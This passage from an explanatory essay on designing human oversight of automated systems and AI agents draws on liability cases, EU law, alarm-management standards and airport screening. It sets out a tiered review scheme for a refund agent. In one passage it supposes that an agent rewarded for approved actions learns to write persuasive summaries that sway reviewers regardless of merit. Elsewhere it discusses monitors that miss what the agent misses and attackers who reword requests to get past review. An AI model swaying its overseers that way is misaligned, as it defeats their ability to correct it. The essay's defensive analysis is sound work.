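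The point about false braking is reasonable. The others are weaker, because a system that takes over steering gives drivers a new reason to look away, and its maker can fairly be expected to deal with that risk. Safeguards against it were uncommon but feasible. Since 2017, General Motors had been selling a Cadillac that watched the driver's face with a camera and allowed hands-free driving only on mapped highways.

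The coalition, whose members want less liability, also repeats the over-warning argument, claiming that warnings written by lawyers will lead consumers to ignore all warnings. But Bloom allowed the claim of inadequate warning partly because the risks of Autopilot might be hard to find in the manual on the car's touchscreen. Adding pages to the manual would make them harder to find, so at least in this case, the law gave makers a reason to write warnings that people can find.

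The $200 million in punitive damages may still change. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have asked the court to throw out the verdict or at least reduce the award. Florida generally caps punitive damages at three times the compensatory award. Bloom compared the $200 million with the victims' full $129 million in compensatory damages, which keeps it well under the cap. The coalition would count only Tesla's share of the compensatory damages, which would limit the punitive damages to about $128 million. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce lists the appeal as pending.

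### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for the nearest operator who takes the blame for a complex system despite having had only limited control over it. She compares the operator to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside, except that the operator protects the technology's reputation. Her examples include the pilots of Air France flight 447, who lost control of their aircraft in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected and left them in a confusing situation.

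The Tempe crash partly fits this description. The operator had no say in the decisions to disable automatic braking and to have her work alone, but she did control where she looked. She may deserve some of the blame and also have taken blame that belongs to others.

The idea fits Wootton Bassett less well, because the driver chose to release the brakes and the company was punished too. It would fit a case in which an employer set up an AI agent to ask a programmer for approval 200 times a day, allowed no time to read the requests, and then disciplined the programmer for approving the one that deleted a database. The approval would be recorded under the programmer's name, but the decision to require so many approvals might not be recorded.

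### What changes in Europe

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026, makes it harder for manufacturers to shift blame to users. Injured people must show that a product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it, but they don't have to prove negligence. A court may presume some of this when the technology makes it excessively difficult to prove.

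The directive counts software, including AI systems, as a product, whether it comes inside a machine or over the internet. It exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A maker can also be liable for a defect caused by a later update or by its failure to provide an update needed for safety.

Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. Courts must consider its reasonably foreseeable use, which the preamble extends to misuse that is not unreasonable in the circumstances, such as a machine operator's lapse of concentration. If the product's purpose is to prevent damage, courts must also consider any failure to do so. The preamble adds that a maker cannot escape liability simply by listing every conceivable side effect. This weakens the incentive to over-warn, since extra warnings no longer give the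 maker much protection.

A court may still reduce or refuse compensation if the victim's own fault contributed to the damage. The German operator left a spare tongue in a door switch because the set-up mode was too slow to cut metal. If he were injured on a new machine of that design, the maker could argue that he had defeated the guard, and he could reply that anyone who knew the job would have foreseen it. An assessment using the ISO method for identifying incentives to defeat a guard would be useful evidence for either side, depending on the result.

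Under the directive, a third party's fault does not reduce what the manufacturer owes the victim. If a case like Benavides arose under it and the court found the car defective, the bystanders could claim their full losses from the manufacturer, which could then try to recover part from the driver. In Florida, Tesla owed only its own third of the compensation. But the directive provides only for compensation, not for punitive damages like the $200 million in Benavides.

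It also leaves gaps that matter for AI agents. Only natural persons can claim, and it covers destroyed data only if they did not use the data for professional purposes. Someone whose agent erased family photographs might have a claim, but a company that lost its customer database would have to rely on its contract or on other law.

### Does punishing users keep safeguards on?

Punishing users can work. Seat-belt use in the United States rose mainly after states began requiring people to wear belts. But police can see when a driver is unbelted, and buckling up takes a second. Few of the safeguards in these cases are as easy to check or comply with.

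At Wootton Bassett, stopping the train would have delayed the crew immediately, while opening the valve carried only a remote chance of prosecution. If a crew expects one bypass in 10,000 to end in court, the penalty would have to be 10,000 times as bad as the delay to outweigh the benefit of avoiding it. If the company checked its recorders and caught one bypass in ten, the penalty would only have to be ten times as bad as the delay, and a reprimand might be enough.

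The threat of punishment also gives people a reason to hide what they have done. A crew that fears prosecution is less likely to report that the horn is too quiet, because the report would invite questions about how they had been coping. Someone who deliberately disables a safeguard and endangers others can still deserve punishment, but holding users liable after an accident seems a weak way to keep safeguards on. Holding employers and makers liable is more promising, because they can check the recorders and fit a louder horn before anyone is hurt. For this to work, they have to be held liable for the conditions they create, as happened in Swindon but not in Tempe.

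## Designing AI oversight that people keep on

Employers and makers can fix the conditions that lead people to defeat a safeguard, and the European Union's AI Act will require some of them to plan for human oversight from the start. Its oversight duties cover "high-risk" AI systems, including many that companies and governments use for hiring, education, migration and access to essential services. The Act divides these duties between the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it.

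### What the AI Act requires

The text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can "effectively" oversee them while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the person in charge must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for malfunctions
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a system's output automatically
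- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system
- bring the system to a safe stop.

The Act is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. At least two qualified people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, although the law may exempt police and border authorities.

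The European Commission's *Article 26* page sets out separate duties for deployers. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a risk.

Neither article requires a person to approve every decision. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) argues that an overseer under Article 14 can intervene without taking part in each decision, and that this may protect people better than the EU's data protection law. That law restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing", so a company can be tempted to add a person who approves everything to avoid the restriction.

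The two articles also don't require anyone to measure how many errors the overseers catch. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* called for this to be tested while the Act was still a proposal.

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation that took effect on 27 July postponed them, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* lists the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that lawmakers wanted companies to have technical standards and guidelines first. Companies with stand-alone systems therefore have about a year to work out what effective oversight would be.

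### Can people do what the rules assume?

Ben Green surveyed 41 laws, guidelines and other documents on oversight in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2021). Twenty restricted decisions made solely by machines, 14 emphasised human discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human involvement. Green argues that all three approaches assume people can recognise when an algorithm is wrong, and that people mostly can't.

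People make mistakes both when they trust automated systems and when they override them. London police judged computer-generated face matches to be correct at three times the actual rate. American judges often overrode algorithms that assess defendants, frequently to detain people the algorithm had recommended releasing. Explanations sometimes made people trust wrong recommendations more, and training reduced automation bias without eliminating it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reports that dermatologists became less accurate when an AI showed them a wrong answer.

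Green's second objection is that ineffective oversight makes a bad system look acceptable. An agency can praise an algorithm's accuracy, then blame an employee when the algorithm fails. After Detroit police arrested the wrong man because of a false facial recognition match, their chief blamed sloppy investigative work. The chief had also admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green would require agencies to publish evidence that an algorithm and its oversight work, and to get public approval before using them. If an algorithm needs frequent overrides, the agency should improve it or stop using it.

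*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) describes the evidence on human oversight as mixed and cites studies in which operators did catch a system's errors. It proposes four conditions for effective oversight: the person needs the power to change the outcome, enough knowledge of the situation, enough self-control to stay attentive and act, and the intention to reduce the risk. The testers who approved planted commands in Anthropic's coding experiment had the power to refuse, but many probably were not paying enough attention.

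Much of Green's evidence also concerns predictions, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. The overseer can't look up the answer, and the algorithm often predicts better than the overseer does. But someone deciding whether a customer has returned a parcel can check the warehouse record, so that kind of review is more promising. Green's demand for evidence still applies. Sterz and colleagues show that oversight can work, but each company has to find out whether its own oversight works.

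### A budget for alerts

Refineries and chemical plants have long had too many alarms, and their industry has set limits. The best-known are in ISA-18.2, an American standard, and EEMUA 191, a British guide whose fourth edition is EEMUA's *Alarm Systems* (2024). IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) combines their targets for each operator:

| Measure | Target | Poor |
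|---|---|---|
| Average alarms in ten minutes | about 1 | more than 2 |
| Most alarms in any ten minutes | 10 or fewer | more than 20 |
| Time spent in an alarm flood | under 1% | over 2.5% |

The average is based on an operator needing about ten minutes to assess a problem, correct it and see the plant respond. Siemens' *Setting a new standard in alarm management* (2021) also reports that, under the standard, an alarm should not exist if the operator doesn't need to respond to it.

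The recommended alarm rates are based mostly on the experience of the committees that wrote them. Automation World's *Consortium Reports New Findings on Alarm Rates* (2010) describes an experiment in which students ran a simulated pipeline. They performed almost equally well at every rate from one to ten alarms per ten minutes, but much worse at 20. Uhack's *Empirically evaluating and developing alarm rate standards* (2010) reports the same sharp drop among 39 participants. At the highest rate, grouping alarms by priority instead of by time improved the students' performance by about 40%. Chemical Processing's *How Many Alarms Can an Operator Handle?* reports that professional operators in a follow-up study benefited less from the grouping and had no other duties during the test.

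So people can handle far more than one alarm in ten minutes, at least for a while. But the experiments don't show how they would respond after months of mostly needless alarms. A budget is useful even if the exact number is somewhat arbitrary, because a team that has reached its limit has to remove an alert before it can add one. The drawback is that the team will have to remove some useful alerts. A company can also meet its budget dishonestly, by silencing whatever sounds most often without finding out why.

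### Sending needless alerts to someone who can fix them

A few faulty alarms often cause most of the noise. HPOG's *Alarm handling* describes a petrochemical plant where nine alarms produced 85% of the activity, and one of them sounded 921 times in a week. The company cut the average rate by 26% by removing a quarter of its alarms and changing another 15%. The rate had been one a minute, so operators would still have had about seven alarms every ten minutes, well above the target. At another site, Snelgar investigated the causes of the worst alarms and identified changes that were projected to reduce the rate by 40%.

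An approval screen for an AI agent could have a "needless" button next to "approve" and "refuse". Each press would be reported to the engineers who maintain the rule that triggered the request, along with a weekly count for each rule. Without this button, reviewers will work around a bad rule, as German machine operators did with bad guards, and the engineers may never hear about it. Handling the reports takes engineers' time, and they need to check a sample of the requests marked needless before changing a rule, because reviewers may have missed the danger.

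### Choosing which actions a person sees

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes human approval of each decision as the strongest and slowest form of control, but one that turns into rubber-stamping when there are too many decisions. A company can avoid this by requiring approval only for actions that are expensive or hard to undo.

The system can also refer cases to a person when the model is uncertain. Sterz and colleagues describe a method called conformal prediction, in which the model gives a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 95%. The system proceeds by itself if the set has one answer, and a person chooses if it has several. On some tasks, people who chose from such a set were more accurate. But that probability holds only if new cases resemble the ones the developers used to set up the method, and people who commit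 fraud have a reason to present unusual ones. A model can also be confident and wrong about a very large payment, so the company should consider the stakes as well as the uncertainty.

Asking people to review fewer requests doesn't guarantee that they review them carefully. In Yan's experiment, people who saw fewer harmless requests were no better at blocking unrequested actions. Selective review also leaves the company with any damage from claims below the threshold, and a dishonest customer can split one large claim into several small ones to stay below it.

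A reviewer can notice problems in a plan that are hard to see in its individual steps. Fifty separate requests to refund €40 look harmless, but a reviewer who sees a plan to refund everyone in a delayed shipment can notice that half of the customers received their parcels on time. Claude Code's users reject plans far more often than single steps, although often for reasons other than safety. After the reviewer approves a plan, the software must hold the agent to the approved list of customers and maximum amount, and ask again before the agent departs from either. Approving a plan as vague as "resolve the complaints" would let the agent do almost anything.

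Green mentions the related technique of asking people for their own decision before showing them the algorithm's. This can improve their judgement, but it takes longer, so it makes most sense for a small number of important cases.

A company can make an agent's mistakes reversible by holding a refund for a day before paying it or keeping deleted records for a month. It can also limit how much the agent can spend. Customers may have to wait longer for their refunds, and somebody still has to notice the mistake in time. Some actions, such as telling a stranger where a customer lives, can't be undone.

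### Switching a check off until Friday

Reviewers sometimes have a good reason to switch a check off. If a courier has lost a lorry full of parcels, asking a reviewer about each refund is pointless. Plant operators who have a good reason to silence an alarm can "shelve" it. According to Siemens, a shelved alarm disappears from the active list and returns after a preset time, and the control system must display a list of all shelved alarms. Siemens' own system also lets operators record why they shelved an alarm.

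An AI agent's approval rules could work the same way. An employee would switch off one rule for one courier, give a reason and choose an end date. The inhibition of Guam's altitude warning had no end date. An end date is very easy to add, though no one seems to have run a trial to measure how much it helps.

The likely failure is that someone renews the exception every Friday without thinking. The software could count renewals and send the third one to a different manager, who would have to fix or remove the rule. This would deal with the bad rule, which hiding the off switch in a menu would not.

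### Testing reviewers with planted mistakes

People overlook rare things even when they are trying to find them. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites an artificial baggage-screening task in which cutting the share of bags that contained a target from 50% to 1% quadrupled the proportion of targets people missed. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* notes that experts, including radiologists and airport screeners, are also susceptible. Harmful actions by an AI agent are usually rare too, so a company should expect reviewers to miss some of them and needs to know how many.

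Many airports already test their baggage screeners with software that adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a real passenger's bag and records whether the screener finds it. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed about 1.2 million of these tests, taken by 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. The software added one of these images to 2.9% of bags.

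The airport also ran covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners found 79% of the items carried in baggage. Those who did well on the planted images also tended to do well in the covert tests, so the planted images measured a useful skill. However, the planted images were easier to spot than real items, so a screener who finds 90% of them will probably find less than 90% of real threats.

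The 79% is much higher than the 13.6% of planted commands that testers refused in Anthropic's experiment. Finding a gun in a bag is a different task from reading a command, so we can't tell how much of the gap comes from working conditions. But the screeners were trained and certified, knew that the airport was testing them, and usually changed position about every 20 minutes. Their result is evidence that people can watch for rare events.

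Short turns may be important. A newsletter from the Swiss research centre CASRA (2018) describes a study in which screeners' detection rate began to fall after ten minutes when their workload was high.

Planted items are more useful for measuring attention than for improving it. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven laboratory attempts to help people find rare targets. Only adding bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, and it also increased false alarms. The breast-screening study found that planted cases did not improve detection beyond what two people achieved by checking every image.

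A fair score requires many tests, because some people get harder ones by chance. Buser and colleagues found that about 100 planted images were enough for a rough measure of a screener's performance, provided the images weren't too easy. They recommend using a more reliable measure, which took an average of 214 images, before a low score affects someone's job.

Unrealistic tests can ruin the method. If reviewers learn to recognise them, a high score shows only that they can spot a test. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 screeners rated planted images and judged that 34% had visible flaws or showed an implausible situation, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. A company should therefore base its planted requests on mistakes and frauds it has seen. It should also make sure the software can never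 carry them out.

### An agent that handles refunds

An online shop might use an AI agent to answer customers, pay refunds and change account details. The agent probably isn't high-risk under the AI Act, since ordinary refunds are not among the listed uses, but the shop still has good reasons to oversee it. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* explains that the classification depends on what a system does and how the company uses it, so it could change if the agent also assessed customers' creditworthiness.

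The agent takes 10,000 actions a day, of which 4,000 change something:

| Tier | Examples | Actions a day | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | looking up an order, answering a question | 6,000 | log only |
| 2 | refund of up to €50 to the original card | 3,000 | fixed limits and a one-day delay before payment |
| 3 | refund of €50 to €500, new delivery address | 850 | automated reviewer, which refers about 50 to a person |
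| 4 | refund over €500 or to a new bank account, new login email, account deletion | 150 | a person approves each one |

Changing the login email is in the top tier, although it costs nothing, because a thief can use the change to take over the account. The fixed limits in the second tier should apply to each customer and to the day's total. Without a daily limit, someone who discovered how to trick the agent could help drain up to €150,000 a day in refunds of €50 or less.

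The shop has 20 person-hours a day for reviews, split among five employees working four-hour shifts. If they had to review all 4,000 changes, each person would get 200 an hour, or one every 18 seconds. Under the tiers, they review 150 top-tier actions, 50 referrals, 33 randomly chosen actions that went through without human review, and 7 planted mistakes. That is 240 a day, or 12 per person per hour. At three minutes each, the reviews take 36 minutes of every hour, which leaves some time for difficult cases and breaks. According to the trade magazine Chemical Engineering, industrial guides also consider 12 alarms an hour the most that is manageable over the long term.

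Suppose 20 of the 4,000 changes are seriously wrong, with 8 in the top tier and 5 among the referrals. Including the planted mistakes, about one in 12 of the actions employees see should be refused, compared with one in 200 if they had to check everything. If they catch about 80% of the mistakes they see, as the airport screeners did, they will stop about 10 of the 20. To do equally well by checking everything, they would have to catch half of the mistakes while spending 18 seconds on each change. The 7 mistakes that don't reach them in time are in the lower tiers, where each costs the shop less.

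As with Windows prompts and coding agents, the approval rate would tell the shop very little. Leaving out the planted items, a perfect reviewer would approve about 94% of the actions, and so would a careless one who refused 13 at random. More useful measures include:

- the share of planted mistakes that reviewers catch, by hour of the shift
- how often a second person disagrees with a refusal
- the share of requests from each rule that lead to a justified refusal
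- losses and complaints that turn up later, in each tier
- how many checks are off, and for how long.

The whole team would see 100 planted mistakes in about 14 working days. At a catch rate of 80%, the margin of error would be about eight percentage points either way, which is small enough to notice a serious problem. Each employee would need about 70 working days to see 100, so the shop shouldn't judge individuals on one bad week.

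Employees might have a catch rate of 30% because the screen hides the delivery record or because three minutes is too short, rather than because they are lazy. The shop should look for such causes before it sends anyone for retraining.

### Where cars and hospitals are a poor guide

Nurses, drivers and refund reviewers can all get many needless alerts, so the advice about workload and fixing bad rules probably applies to AI oversight too. But some problems in AI oversight are new, or much worse than in nursing or driving.

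Unlike a lane camera, which beeps, an AI agent can influence its reviewer by writing a fluent paragraph about why a customer deserves a €900 refund. If its developers reward it for actions that people approve, it may learn to write persuasive summaries whether or not the refunds are justified, even without intending to deceive anyone. Since explanations can increase people's trust in wrong recommendations, the approval screen should show the order, payment and delivery records before the agent's summary.

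Agents also face adversaries who, unlike a gas leak, can adapt. A dishonest customer can keep rewording a request until it gets through. Airports are a better comparison here than hospitals, because smugglers also adapt. If a reviewer misses 11% of harmful requests and attempts are independent, someone who tries ten times has about a 69% chance of succeeding at least once. The shop should therefore count refusals for each customer and stop the agent from dealing with anyone who collects several.

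Speed is another difference. An agent that pays one €50 refund a second could pay out €9,000 while an employee spends three minutes reading about the first. The AI Act's stop button would help only if someone noticed the problem in time. The Tempe operator could not have done that by waiting for the alert. Limiting how fast the agent can act gives people time to use the button.

An automated reviewer is fast enough, but it may have the same blind spots as the agent, especially if both use the same model. Suppose it misses 5% of ordinary harmful actions, but 80% of those caused by a misunderstanding it shares with the agent. If one harmful action in ten is of the second kind, it misses 12.5% overall. Adding a second reviewer with the same blind spots and miss rates would reduce that only to 6.6%, even if the two reviewers' errors were independent within each kind of action. Squaring 12.5%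 gives 1.6%, which is too low because both reviewers tend to miss the same kind of action.

A much simpler check that catches only half of all harmful actions would do slightly better, letting through 6.3%, if its errors were independent of the reviewer's. For refunds, that check could be a program that compares each payment with the warehouse record. People's errors aren't automatically independent of the reviewer's, since Anthropic's testers did even worse on the commands that its reviewer missed.

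Human skills can also decline. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) argues that people stay able to oversee an AI system by practicing the work that the system now does for them. An employee who hasn't handled a refund in two years may not notice a strange one. The shop could have its reviewers handle cases from start to finish for part of each week. This would take up some of the time the agent was supposed to save, but it would also give the reviewers a break from the queue.

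### When to drop human approval

Human approval of the shop's small refunds costs more than it saves. If an employee costs €20 an hour, a three-minute review costs €1. Suppose one small refund in 1,000 is wrong, the average loss is €30, and the employee catches 80% of mistakes. Each review then saves about 2.4 cents on average, roughly a fortieth of its cost. In the top tier, where 8 actions in 150 are wrong, the same review would save about €34 on average if the average loss were €800.

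Needless approvals also take attention away from the cases in which a person could help, and they can make the employee a "moral crumple zone", someone who is blamed for a system's failures despite having little control over it. If the shop tests an automated reviewer on planted mistakes and finds that it catches far more than its employees do, keeping the employees in charge of approvals in that tier mainly preserves the appearance of human control. The shop could drop those approvals and still keep oversight, since employees could monitor the agent, stop it and reverse what it has done.

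The case for keeping human approval is strongest when a mistake is permanent or affects someone's rights. A false face match can put an innocent person in jail, and compensation can't undo that. A high average catch rate is also not enough if the rare misses are catastrophic or an attacker can find them deliberately. An automated reviewer may do well on the kinds of mistakes its developers thought to plant but badly on a new kind, which an experienced employee might notice is odd. The person affected may also deserve a decision from someone who can listen, make an exception and take responsibility for the outcome.

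These reasons justify keeping a person only if that person can do the job. An employee who has 18 seconds and no access to the records can't protect an applicant from being wrongly refused a benefit. The agency then has to hire more reviewers, give them better information or let the system make fewer decisions. If it can't do any of those, Green seems right that it shouldn't use the system for that purpose, with or without a person to approve the result.
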